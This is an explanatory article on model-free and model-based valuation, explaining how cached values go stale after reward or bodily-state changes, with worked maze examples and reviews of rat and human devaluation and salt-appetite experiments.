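# Model-free and model-based valuation: why learned values go out of date when rewards or environments change

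## Rewards, cached values and planning

Model-free and model-based valuation are two ways for a learner, such as a rat, a person or a computer program, to judge how good an action is. A model-free learner keeps a score for each action, adjusts it after each try, and picks the action with the highest score. A model-based learner keeps a description of its surroundings (what leads to what, and what each outcome is worth) and uses it to calculate the scores each time it has to choose. Both terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a learner finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

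Psychologists had argued over much the same distinction for decades. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2020) describes the two positions. Edward Thorndike held that a reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response, but that the animal does not learn to associate the response with the reward itself. Edward Tolman held that animals learn something more like a map of the outcomes their actions lead to. If an outcome loses its value, Tolman's account predicts that the animal will stop working for it, while Thorndike's predicts that it will continue. Psychologists now call behaviour goal-directed if it changes when its outcome loses value, and habitual if it does not. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposed that the brain uses both kinds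 of valuation, with model-free valuation producing habitual behaviour and model-based valuation producing goal-directed behaviour.

### A maze with two boxes

A small maze is enough to define the terms. From the start, turning Left leads to room A and then to box X, which gives a reward of 10. Turning Right leads to room B and then to box Y, which gives a reward of 4. Each trip ends at a box, and the next begins at the start.

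The start and the two rooms are *states*, the situations the learner can be in. Left and Right are *actions*. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next after an action. In the maze, an action taken in a given state always has the same result, but in other problems the result is often random, and theorists write P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The *reward* is the immediate signal of how good an outcome is for the learner. It is 10 at X, 4 at Y and 0 everywhere else. A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always turn Left".

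The *value* of a state or an action is the total future reward that the learner can expect from it, supposing that it follows some given policy afterwards. Theorists usually let distant rewards count for less. They multiply each reward by a *discount* factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that the total becomes

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The maze has no discounting (γ = 1), so the value of Left is 10 and that of Right is 4. If γ were 0.9, the 10 in box X would be worth 9 at the start of the maze, because it arrives on the second move.

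Rewards are primary and values are predictions of them, but a learner chooses actions by their values. Entering room A, for example, gives no reward itself and is the right choice only because of the rewards that follow. The learner receives rewards directly from the environment or its own body, but it has to estimate values and keep revising them. A value estimate can therefore stay the same after the reward it predicts has changed.

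### Storing values

The best-known model-free method is temporal-difference (TD) learning. After each step the learner compares the value it had stored for the state it has just left with a newer estimate, which is the reward it received plus the stored value of the state it has now reached. The difference is the TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The learner then moves the old value part of the way towards the newer estimate:

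V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves V(s). The same rule applies to actions, with the stored value of an action, such as Left, replacing V(s).

With α = 0.5, every value starts at 0. On the first trip Left, the learner enters room A, receives nothing, and has a stored value of 0 for A, so the error is 0 and Left stays at 0. It then reaches box X, where the error is 10, and A's value rises to 5. On the second trip, Left moves halfway towards that 5, to 2.5, and A rises to 7.5. Left reaches 5 on the third trip and 6.875 on the fourth. After seven trips it is about 9.4 and still approaching 10. The reward's effect spreads backwards, one state per trip at first, because the learner corrects each value only against the next one along. Dopamine neurons show a similar pattern, responding at first to a reward and later, with training, to the stimuli that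 predict it. Daw and colleagues count this as a reason to think that animals use TD learning.

Daw and colleagues call this kind of storage caching. A cached value is a single number with no record of the outcomes behind it, or in their phrase "divorced from the outcomes themselves". Drummond and Niv point out that a learner therefore cannot remove the part of a total that a change has spoiled, because it never stored the parts. Suppose the 10 for Left had come from a crumb worth 2 in the corridor and 8 more in the box. If the box drops to 1, the right value is now 3, but a learner that knows only the 10 and the new payout cannot work that out.

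### Working values out

A planner arrives at the same numbers from a model, which consists of the transition probabilities and the rewards. It can learn these simply by keeping track of what followed what. The values must then satisfy the Bellman equation. For a learner that will take the best action at every later step, the equation reads

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

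where Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, R is the reward on the way, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. In words, an action is worth the reward it brings at once plus the value of the best action in the state it leads to, averaged over the states it might lead to.

Each value in the equation depends on later ones, so a planner can expand the equation one step at a time until the trip ends. The path left, then A, then X gives 0 + 10, while right, then B, then Y gives 0 + 4. Daw and colleagues call this tree search because the possible futures branch at every choice.

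TD learning moves cached values toward a solution of the same equation, or of a version that averages over the learner's policy instead of taking the best action. Once the values satisfy the equation, the TD error is zero on average and they stop drifting. So with enough experience in an environment that doesn't change, the TD learner and the planner arrive at the same values.

The planner needs fewer trips than the TD learner to reach these values. After one trip each way, it knows the whole maze and can compute the values 10 and 4. After the same two trips, the TD learner still has 0 for both actions, because only the values of the rooms have changed. Daw and colleagues describe this as a difference in how efficiently the methods use experience. In a search, a new observation immediately affects the value of every action that could lead to it, while in TD learning its effect reaches earlier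 actions only after repeated trips.

Planning many steps ahead takes a lot of computation. With two choices at every step, a search three steps deep has eight sequences to compare, and a search twenty steps deep has more than a million. Practical planners therefore look at only some of the branches, which makes their answers less accurate, and Daw and colleagues treat the inaccuracy as growing with each step of the search. Drummond and Niv compare this to expert chess, where players in the middle of a game rarely look many moves ahead and rely on their knowledge of good positions, but near the end work through all the relevant lines. A TD learner looks up one number per action, however far off the reward is. Caching these numbers is sensible because, after long training in a stable environment, they yield the best choices with almost no computation.

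### After box X changes

Both learners now train until they have the right values, 10 for Left and 4 for Right. An experimenter then changes the reward in box X to 1. She puts each learner directly into room A, skipping the turn at the start, and lets it walk to the box repeatedly until it has fully learned the new reward. This lowers the TD learner's cached value of room A to 1 and changes one entry in the planner's model.

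Back at the start, the planner computes 0 + 1 for Left and 0 + 4 for Right, so it turns Right without first having to turn Left and receive the lower reward. The TD learner turns Left because its cached values are still 10 for Left and 4 for Right. Its stay in room A did not change the value of Left, because the rule updates an action's value only when the learner takes that action. When it turns Left, the error is 0 + 1 − 10 = −9, and the rule lowers the cached value by 4.5, half the size of the error.

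| Trip after the change | Cached value of Left | Cached value of Right | Choice | Reward | New cached value of Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | Left | 1 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 4 | Left | 1 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 4 | Right | 4 | 3.25 |

The TD learner makes two trips Left, earning 1 each time when it could have earned 4, and then switches. The number of these bad trips depends on the step size α, but it is always at least one. After n trips the cached value of Left is 1 + 9(1 − α)ⁿ, and the learner keeps turning Left until that value falls below 4. This takes eleven trips when α is 0.1 and one when α is 1. But a learner with α at 1 ignores everything except the latest outcome, which works badly when rewards vary by chance.

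The time in room A did help a little. If the learner had encountered the new payout only at the end of ordinary trips, it would have made four bad trips instead of two (again with α at 0.5), because Left's value could not have started falling until A's had.

A TD learner may also never recover from some changes. Suppose X still yields 10 but the reward in box Y rises to 20. The learner discovers this when placed in room B, but its cached values at the start are still 10 and 4. It turns Left and receives the predicted 10, so it has no error to learn from. Unless it sometimes tries the action with the lower cached value, it will keep turning Left indefinitely.

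Kool, Cushman and Gershman explain in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2018) that after a change, a model-free learner has to relearn its entire set of cached values through experience, while a model-based learner can edit one part of its model and the effects will spread when it next computes values. "Entire" is too strong for this maze, where the values of Right and of room B are as accurate as before. But the TD learner cannot identify which values are still accurate, because it keeps no record of which ones depended on box X.

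### The revaluation test

The maze experiment is an example of a general three-phase test. First, the learner trains from a starting point until its choices settle. Then the experimenter changes something elsewhere and lets the learner discover the change without making the starting choice again. Finally, the learner returns to the start, and the experimenter records what it does before it has any new experience there.

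In the animal version that Daw and colleagues describe, hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then devalue the pellets, by feeding the rats beforehand or by pairing the food with illness, and give the rats the lever again without delivering any pellets. If the lever still delivered pellets, a rat could press it, find the pellet disgusting and learn the new value of pressing during the test, so the experimenters could mistake a habit for planning. The same problem arises in the maze, where the TD learner and the planner both turn Right by the third trip, so an experimenter who looked only at later trips could not tell them apart. Because a lever that produces nothing gives any rat a reason to stop pressing, the experimenters compare the rats with others whose food they have not devalued.

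The middle phase can change something other than a reward. In reward revaluation, the worth of an outcome changes, as it did for box X. In transition revaluation, a state starts to lead somewhere else. Drummond and Niv give the everyday example of someone who hears that the usual road home is blocked. A planner can take another route straight away, but a model-free learner has to drive up to the block before its cached values can reflect it. In policy revaluation, the best later choice changes, as would happen if room A had two boxes and the better one became the worse.

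Either result of the test has more than one possible explanation. A learner that switches at once has used more than a cached value for the starting action, but it may not have searched a model at the moment of choice. It might have revised its cached values beforehand by rehearsing remembered transitions, as Dyna algorithms do, or combined the new reward with a stored forecast of which states it will visit (a successor representation). A learner that fails to switch may be relying on cached values, but it may also have missed the change, or be planning with a model that does not connect room A to the start. Careful experimenters therefore check the middle phase separately, for instance by testing whether the rats still eat the pellets when they are freely available.

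### What counts as stale

A stale value is a stored value that was right for earlier conditions but is wrong for present ones. The value of 10 for Left was correct until box X changed, which made it stale. The value of 5 that Left had after three training trips was also wrong, but only because learning was unfinished.

Other wrong values look much the same from outside but need a different repair. Suppose box X has only ever held one pellet, but a broken counter reports ten. The learner's reward is the signal it receives, so its cached value of 10 for Left is an accurate prediction of that reward. A planner that learned its rewards from the same counter will also compute 10. More trips or replanning won't correct either value until somebody fixes the counter.

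A learner might instead face a second maze that looks identical from the start but has an empty box on the left. If it was trained only in the first maze, it turns Left, and its value of 10 is wrong. This value is not stale, because the first maze has not changed and the 10 was never right for the second. The learner has applied a value to conditions its training did not cover, and it lacks experience of both mazes and a cue that tells them apart. In practice, this case can be hard to distinguish from staleness, because a learner at the start cannot tell whether it is in an old maze that has been altered or in a new one. An observer who knows the history can distinguish the two by asking whether the value was ever right for this state.

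A planner's model can also go out of date. If the planner never sees the new payout, its model still has 10 at box X, and it will compute a value for Left that is as wrong as the cached one. But the planner needs only one look into the box to correct the entry, and its next calculation at the start will use the new payout, while the TD learner still has to make the bad trips.

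## Rats that keep working for food they no longer want

Psychologists call the lever-and-pellet version of the revaluation test outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson developed it in the early 1980s. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure in which the experimenter makes the pellets less appealing while the rat is away from the lever and the magazine, the recess where the food arrives. The experimenter either lets the rat eat its fill of pellets in its home cage or follows a meal of pellets with lithium chloride, which makes the rat feel ill.

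The lever delivers no food in the final test, so the devaluation can affect pressing only if the rat learned in training that this lever produces that food. Drummond and Niv point out that the rat neither saw nor pressed the lever while the experimenter was devaluing the food, so any direct link that training formed between seeing the lever and pressing it should be as strong as before.

### The overtraining effect

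Whether rats keep pressing a lever for devalued food depends on how long they have trained. After moderate training (perhaps four daily sessions), they press far less for devalued pellets than for pellets they still like. After extensive training (perhaps fifteen sessions), they keep pressing for the devalued food. Adams reported this overtraining effect in 1982, and others, including Killcross and Coutureau in 2003, have found it since. The overtrained rats probably know what the lever produces, because they have had the most opportunity to learn it.

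Long training does not always make rats inflexible. Colwill and Rescorla (1985) studied rats with two actions that earned two different foods. Daw and colleagues report that in tasks of this kind, even extensively trained actions stay sensitive to devaluation. Drummond and Niv suggest two possible reasons. A rat that divides its time between two actions gets half as much practice at each, so its cached values take longer to become reliable. Or the two cached values may be about equal, so the rat has to think about the foods themselves to choose.

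The reward schedule also matters. On a ratio schedule, each pellet requires a certain number of presses. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after some time has passed and the next press collects it, so pressing faster earns little extra. *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022) cites several rodent studies in which interval schedules produced habits sooner than ratio schedules for similar amounts of training.

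Devaluing a food may change some of an overtrained rat's actions but not others. Killcross and Coutureau found that overtrained rats kept pressing a lever for devalued food but checked the food magazine less often. Daw and colleagues, who reproduce these data, warn that this evidence is weaker. The drop in magazine visits was statistically significant only when the analysis pooled the intact rats with two groups that had brain lesions, and few other experiments have measured magazine visits after long training.

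Balleine and colleagues found a clearer contrast in 2005, in an experiment that Drummond and Niv describe. Their rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. They learned this while hungry and were tested when full. They kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. The same rats were therefore habitual about one action and goal-directed about the next. Daw and colleagues attribute the difference to how reliable each valuation system's estimates are, since the pull is one step nearer the food and so easier to plan.

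The overtraining effect is also less reliable than textbooks suggest. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) cites work by Garr and colleagues as an example of rat experiments that did not reproduce it.

### Lesions that remove one kind of control

Lesion experiments give better evidence than behaviour alone that rats have two kinds of control. Several involve the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that receives a lot of dopamine. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) compared overtrained rats with lesions of the dorsolateral striatum, its upper outer part, to overtrained rats given sham surgery. The sham group kept pressing for devalued food, but the lesioned rats pressed less, as moderately trained rats do. Daw and colleagues note that rats with such damage learn the task fairly normally, so the lesion does not simply impair learning. Blocking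 dopamine in the same region during training has a similar effect.

Damage to the dorsomedial striatum, which is nearer the midline, has the opposite effect. The behavior of rats with these lesions becomes habitual early in training (Dolan and Dayan, 2013, *Goals and Habits in the Brain*).

Two neighbouring regions of the prefrontal cortex show the same opposition. Killcross and Coutureau found that moderately trained rats with lesions of the prelimbic cortex kept pressing for devalued food, as overtrained rats do. Dolan and Dayan report that, after both short and long training, rats with prelimbic lesions ignore devaluation, while those with lesions of the infralimbic cortex respond to it.

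A general impairment, such as poor memory or a weaker appetite, could not easily explain both results, because the lesions change behaviour in opposite directions. The results also suggest that the two kinds of control operate in parallel. When one is damaged, the other controls behaviour, even at a stage of training when it normally would not. An intact overtrained rat probably still knows that the lever produces the pellets but acts without using that knowledge.

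Prelimbic lesions disrupt goal-directed behaviour if they are made before training, but not if they are made afterwards. Rats therefore seem to need the prelimbic cortex to learn what their actions produce, but not to use that knowledge later. This makes it hard to argue that a rat searches its model there when it chooses an action. The lesions separate habitual from goal-directed control, but we cannot tell from them what a habit consists of.

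### From persistent pressing to cached values

Daw and colleagues interpret habits as actions that a rat chooses by cached value. A cached value doesn't record that the reward was a pellet, so devaluing the pellets in the home cage can't lower it. A rat that relies on cached values should therefore press the lever as much after devaluation as before. Because overtrained rats do keep pressing, the conclusion is that they rely on cached values.

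The argument's assumption about cached values is true by definition, so its weak point is the final inference from persistent lever pressing to cached values. Rats would also keep pressing if their behavior depended on some other process that ignores which food they earn, or if the devaluation had failed to put them off the pellets.

A failure to devalue the food is not a good explanation for the rats' continued pressing, because the same treatments reduce pressing in moderately trained rats and in overtrained rats with dorsolateral lesions. In the lever-and-chain experiment, the rats that kept pressing the lever when sated pulled the chain less, so they had evidently lost some interest in the food.

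Other processes that are insensitive to outcomes are harder to exclude. The oldest candidate is Thorndike's idea of a link between the sight of the lever and the act of pressing. Drummond and Niv treat model-free learning as a formal version of that idea, but the two differ. A cached value is a prediction of reward, so it falls when an outcome is worse than predicted, while a link contains no prediction to correct.

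### Habits that store no value

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig argued in 2019 that habits may not store values. On this view, an action becomes habitual because the animal has performed it often in the same situation. Reward still matters indirectly, because another process has to detect which actions bring reward and select them often enough for the habit to form.

Unlike a cached value, a habit strength rises after every choice of an action, whether or not the choice is rewarded. Suppose both start at 0.5 and move halfway towards their targets each time the learner chooses the action. The cached value's target is the reward, 1 or 0, while the habit strength's target is always 1 because the learner chose the action. After a rewarded choice, both rise to 0.75. After an unrewarded choice, the cached value falls to 0.25, but the habit strength still rises to 0.75.

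Outcome devaluation cannot distinguish these two learners, because the food is devalued away from the lever and neither learner's stored number changes. The way to distinguish them is to observe what each does after its own mistakes.

Collins (2025) did this in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning*, which reanalyses seven datasets from 594 people. In the main task, participants saw between two and six pictures in a block and had to learn which of three actions was correct for each. Because each picture had two wrong actions, Collins could check whether people who made an error chose the wrong action they had tried less often, as they should if each failure lowered an action's value.

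People avoided their earlier errors when they had only a few pictures to learn, but with six pictures the avoidance disappeared in four of the five datasets that included that condition. Late in learning, participants in two datasets tended to repeat whichever error they had made more often before. Models that combined working memory with ordinary model-free learning predicted much more avoidance than people showed, even when Collins set the model-free part so that it learned nothing from failures.

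The best-fitting model combined working memory with a habit process that, like the one in the calculation above, strengthened the chosen action whether the feedback was "correct" or "incorrect". This model also fitted best in a version of the task with probabilistic feedback. In simulations, the habit process performed at chance alone but did well when combined with working memory, because memory steered early choices towards rewarded actions and the habit process then learned to repeat them. Together, they behaved much like a single learner gradually updating its values.

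*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) supports the part of this account about memory. It describes how an automated search discovered models of how people choose among four keys that pay between 1 and 100 points. Closer analysis of the best model showed that a simple rule, overwriting the chosen key's old value with the latest reward, could replace what had first seemed to be a gradual update. The model still included some incremental learning, because the values of the unchosen keys did change gradually.

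Collins's participants learned new associations in each block and were neither overtrained nor given devalued rewards, so her results cannot show what an overtrained rat has stored. They do weaken the assumption that slow, reward-driven improvement must come from cached values. De Wit and colleagues mention a further problem for the cached-value account, which comes from two studies. Both used a choice task to estimate how much each person relied on each kind of valuation, then gave a separate, simple devaluation test. People with higher model-based scores adjusted better to the devaluation, but model-free scores were unrelated to how well people adjusted. If persistent responding came from cached values, the people who relied on them most should have persisted most.

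Rats need dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum to form habits, but this finding is compatible with either account, whether or not habits store cached values. Dopamine neurons behave as though they signal a reward prediction error, which had seemed to be evidence for cached values. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) have connected dopamine with an action prediction error instead, which measures how unexpected an action was regardless of its reward. This signal could train a habit that stores no value.

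### Habits as sequences

Dezfouli and Balleine have proposed that habits are sequences of actions that the animal performs as a unit. A rat that has pressed the lever and then visited the food magazine thousands of times may choose the whole routine rather than each step, with each movement setting off the next. *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) presents a similar theory in which the two systems cooperate. A stimulus-response memory handles the mechanics of actions and sequences, and a separate incentive memory evaluates them, including their costs.

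This would explain why practice matters, because a routine needs repetition to hold together. It also means that the inflexible part of behaviour need not contain any values. But if rats evaluate a routine as a whole, it is unclear why they start one that ends in food they no longer want. The lever-and-chain experiment raises a second problem. Rats running through a fixed press-and-pull sequence should continue to the pull, but these rats pressed the lever and then held back from pulling the chain. The theory can accommodate this if rats can break off a sequence partway, but the sequence then explains less of their behaviour.

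### Whether overtraining works on people

For several years the main evidence that overtraining makes people act out of habit was an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues (2009). Participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys for M&Ms and Fritos, while a picture showed which snack was available. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three. Each then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. In a test without rewards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group carried on. Dolan and Dayan add that the longer-trained group showed growing activity in the posterior putamen, part of the region that corresponds to the rat's dorsolateral striatum.

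De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits by extra training, and all five attempts failed.

| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 trials per picture | 33 trials per picture | Experimenters disconnected one electrode |
| Pressing pedals to avoid noise | 72 | 4 trials per picture | 48, or 96 over two days | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
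| Pressing keys for coins | 43 | 32 trials per picture | 160 over three days | Instructions said that some coins now cost points |
| Pressing keys for snacks, New York | 64 | One day, about 1,900 presses | Three days, about 8,600 presses | Participants ate one snack until full |
| Pressing keys for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | One day, about 2,100 presses | Three days, about 11,400 presses | Participants ate one snack until full |

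In the shock experiment, people reduced their responses by 74% on the side where the electrode no longer delivered shocks and by 2% on the other. Training for 33 trials did not make people significantly less selective than training for two. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training length, but the result is hard to explain by habit, because the group with 96 trials was, if anything, more sensitive to the change than the group with 48.

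The two snack experiments closely copied Tricomi's procedure, but outside the scanner. In Amsterdam, the one-day group's pressing rose by 0.31 presses per second for the snack they still wanted and fell by 1.1 for the other, a gap of about 1.4. The three-day group's rates fell by 0.26 and 1.65 for the same two snacks, almost the same gap. In the coin task and both snack tasks, a statistical comparison favoured a model without a training effect by a factor of about four, which is moderate evidence against such an effect.

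De Wit and colleagues list some differences that might matter. In the snack tasks, they reminded participants every day that they could stop pressing for a snack they no longer wanted, while Tricomi's participants were told this only on the first day. Three of the five tasks also let people choose between responses, which tends to keep rats goal-directed. People did still respond somewhat for devalued outcomes in every experiment, but extra training did not increase this responding.

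Pool and colleagues then repeated the snack experiment with 306 people in four laboratories, after registering their analysis in advance. None of their five samples showed a significant effect of training. When they combined their data with those of Tricomi and de Wit, the shift away from the devalued snack had a standardised size of 0.54 after one day of training and 0.41 after three. This decrease fits the rat results, but it could easily have arisen by chance.

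Other methods have produced the same result. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* (2019) found no more habitual avoidance after five times as much training, all of it in one session. The 2022 revaluation task mentioned above also showed no effect of repetition on habitual responding, although participants with more practice said their responses felt more automatic. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) kept the reward's value the same but changed the effect of pressing a key, from making the reward more likely to making it less likely. Across three experiments, people with three days of training reduced their key pressing just as much as people with less training.

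### Already habitual, or never habitual

Pool and colleagues suspected that their averages combined two kinds of participant. A cluster analysis placed 94 people in a group that changed their pressing after the devaluation and 212 in a group that barely did. The second group made up about two thirds of the short-training condition and slightly more of the long-training condition. They suggested that the task may create habits so quickly that most people are habitual after a day and further training makes no difference. In an exploratory analysis, people who reported little anxiety and worry showed an overtraining effect, while more anxious people seemed habitual from the start.

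Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think that most of these people had never formed a habit. Someone full of M&Ms knows that the experimenter will not make them eat more, and may keep pressing to earn some for later or because they are bored. Such a person is pursuing a goal, but the test classifies them as habitual. The snacks' average appeal ratings fell, but an average can fall a long way even if some people's ratings hardly change. *Kicking the habit* (2018) raised a related worry about a different task. Further tests showed that participants knew about the outcomes, and this knowledge could have guided their seemingly habitual responses.

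To test their explanation, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each worth money. After training, a message warned participants that one of the two would now reduce their earnings. Of the 107 students in the analysis, 55 had trained for one day and 52 for three. The amount of training again made no difference, but this time most participants behaved in a goal-directed way. Those who still pressed for the devalued picture tended to give ratings suggesting that they had missed or misunderstood the warning. Vázquez-Millán's group also reanalysed the data from Pool's group and from a replication by Gera and colleagues, and found the same relation between weak devaluation and persistent pressing. They did not find the link with anxiety.

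That is a serious objection to the idea that people form habits within a day. But switching from food to money changed more than the strength of the devaluation. Some of the apparent habits may have disappeared because a written warning about losing money made people stop and think, a concern de Wit and colleagues had raised about their own coin task. The scanner no longer looks like the explanation for Tricomi's result, since Gera and colleagues used one and still found no effect of training.

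People may also form habits and then override them. In forced-response experiments by Hardwick and others, summarised by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, participants gave old responses that had become wrong when they had to respond almost at once, but responded correctly when they had longer to prepare. A devaluation test that lets participants press at their own pace would miss such habits. The rushed errors can't be used to tell whether the habit is a cached value or a direct link between picture and key, because both would produce the old response.

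## Rats that seek salt they had learned to avoid

The devaluation test counts a rat as goal-directed if it presses less for food that has lost its appeal. This assumes that a planning rat knows about the loss. But a planner's model can be out of date, as its entry for box X was until the planner looked inside. A change in the learner's own body can also make that entry wrong, even if the box stays the same. For example, if X holds a food pellet that was worth 10 to a hungry rat, the pellet is worth much less once the rat has eaten a large meal.

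A planner could store only what each outcome is, such as a pellet or a mouthful of salt water, and work out its value from the body's current state. Or it could store a value with each outcome, learned from eating or drinking it. That stored value would be a cache inside the model, and like any other cache it could go out of date. There is evidence from rats for both methods.

### A lever that came before salt

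Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained twelve rats with a metal lever that slid out of the wall while a sound played. A tube implanted in the rat's mouth then delivered a squirt of 9% sodium chloride solution, about three times as salty as seawater. Pressing the lever had no effect. A different lever on the opposite wall signaled a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing.

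The rats soon learned to approach the sugar lever and nibble it. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall when it appeared. The salt solution made them gape, which is how rats show disgust.

After at least 50 pairings of lever and taste, the experimenters injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together mimic the body's signals of severe sodium deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, they presented the salt lever again but delivered no salt. The first time it appeared, the rats went straight to it and within a few seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the injections had not simply made them more excitable. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that experience with the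 sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to treat another metal lever as attractive.

The rats tasted the salt in their new state only afterwards. It now produced about forty times as many signs of pleasure, such as licking movements, as on any previous day. These tastings did not make the lever any more attractive. Several days later, when the rats' sodium levels had recovered, the lever became partly repulsive again, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the test.

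### Why a cached value stays negative

Suppose the salt lever has a cached value of −1 after training. When the lever first appears in the test, nothing has followed it yet, so its value is still −1 and the rat should back away. If the lever kept appearing without salt, its value would rise towards 0, but never above it.

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, express the problem by writing value as V(s, m), where s is the situation and m is the state of the body. TD learning adjusts V(s, m) using rewards received in state m. If the body changes to a new state m′, the rule gives no hint of what V(s, m′) should be. A planner can calculate it:

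V(s, m′) = r(s, m′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) r(s′, m′) + …

Here r(s, m′) is the value of situation s to a body in state m′. To use the equation, the rat must know that the lever leads to a salty taste and be able to work out the value of that taste to a body short of sodium.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes an earlier model that adjusts the cached value directly, using a factor κ that represents the current state of the brain and body. In the version that Robinson and Berridge apply to salt, the learned reward r becomes r + log κ. In the normal state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and a learned value of −1 stays at −1. If sodium deficiency raises κ to 20, the natural logarithm is about 3 and the lever's value rises to about +2. Another version multiplies r by κ, but that would turn −1 into −20 and make the lever more repulsive.

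Dayan and Berridge, one of whom helped to build this model, say that it describes the change without explaining how the brain produces it. To apply the right κ, the rat must know which lever predicts salt and which predicts sugar, and a cached value does not include that information. They conclude that the rats used some kind of model.

An ordinary planner would also have failed this test if it had relied on remembered values of intense saltiness, because the rats' past experiences of that taste were all unpleasant. Dayan and Berridge therefore argue that the rats worked out a new value from the identity of the taste and their present need. They did not have a full algorithm, but they describe a simple candidate that goes back to Pavlov. The lever comes to activate some of the brain's responses to salt itself, so whatever makes salt attractive to a salt-deficient rat also makes the lever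 attractive. This needs only one step of prediction and no search through a tree of possible futures. It may not need the cortex, since Wirsig and Grill found in 1982 that rats without a neocortex could still revalue what they had learned about salt when they became short of it.

A learner might also store a separate forecast of the amount of each kind of outcome, such as salt or sugar, and weight each forecast by current need. *Reward Bases* (2024) reports that its model of learning about several types of reward reproduces the salt result, while standard TD learning cannot. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a single cached value but weaker evidence for full planning.

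The result also complicates the link between dopamine and cached values. In a separate group of rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after being active. The salt lever and sodium deficiency together raised Fos more than fourfold in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons. Dayan and Berridge report no significant rise there from the deficiency alone. If the extra activity included dopamine release, which Fos does not measure directly, dopamine can reflect values that are not cached.

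### Food that rats must eat first

Balleine and Dickinson's experiments on trained actions gave nearly the opposite result. Byrnes's *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* compares the two lines of work and describes one of these experiments. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them with the lever and chain disconnected. Sugar water should now have been the better choice, but the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats had received both foods while thirsty before they saw the lever or chain. In the same test, these rats strongly preferred the lever.

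Changes in hunger had a similar effect. In 1992 Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets and tested them when they were full. They pressed as much as hungry rats did, unless they had previously eaten the pellets while full. Rats trained when full and tested when hungry pressed slowly if they had never eaten the pellets while hungry. In what psychologists call *incentive learning*, a rat has to consume an outcome in a given bodily state before its trained actions reflect the outcome's value in that state.

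An older maze experiment, published by Thistlethwaite in 1952, fits the same pattern. Dayan and Berridge describe how rats trained while thirsty kept going to the water when they were hungry and ignored the food. The rats switched to the food once they had tasted it while hungry.

On the standard reading, which is Dickinson and Balleine's, the goal-directed system stores a value for each outcome and revises it only through experience. A full rat still knows that the lever produces pellets, but it plans with the out-of-date value it learned for pellets when it was hungry. Byrnes retells a similar experience that Dickinson had on holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he set off thirsty to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put the fruit in his mouth.

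If this reading is right, a rat can fail the devaluation test even though it is planning. The usual test partly avoids this problem, because a rat that eats pellets until it is full tastes them as its appetite fades. This is also why the salt experiment needed a state that was entirely new to the rats. The evidence is less clear for foods paired with illness. Balleine and Dickinson found that rats pressed the lever less only if they had tasted the food again after the illness, but Rescorla later questioned whether that second tasting was necessary.

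Dayan and Berridge suggest that a model's estimate could also miss a change because long training may blur the rat's representation of the outcome from a particular food into something like "tasty food". An aversion to the particular food would then leave "tasty food" as attractive as before. They cite a 2004 study by Holland in which a cue for a devalued food still made rats press harder for it, even though the cue no longer drew them to the food dish as much. Overtrained rats might therefore keep pressing because they are planning with a vague model, and a devaluation test alone could not distinguish this from pressing driven by a cached value.

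### What the tasting does

Daw and colleagues think that the planner already has the right value for the pellet when the rat is full, but that this estimate is uncertain because the state is new. The cached value for the lever does not reflect the change of state, so its uncertainty stays low. In their theory, the system with the less uncertain estimate controls the action, so the rat keeps pressing the lever based on the cached value. Eating the pellets while full confirms the planner's estimate and lowers its uncertainty until the planner takes control.

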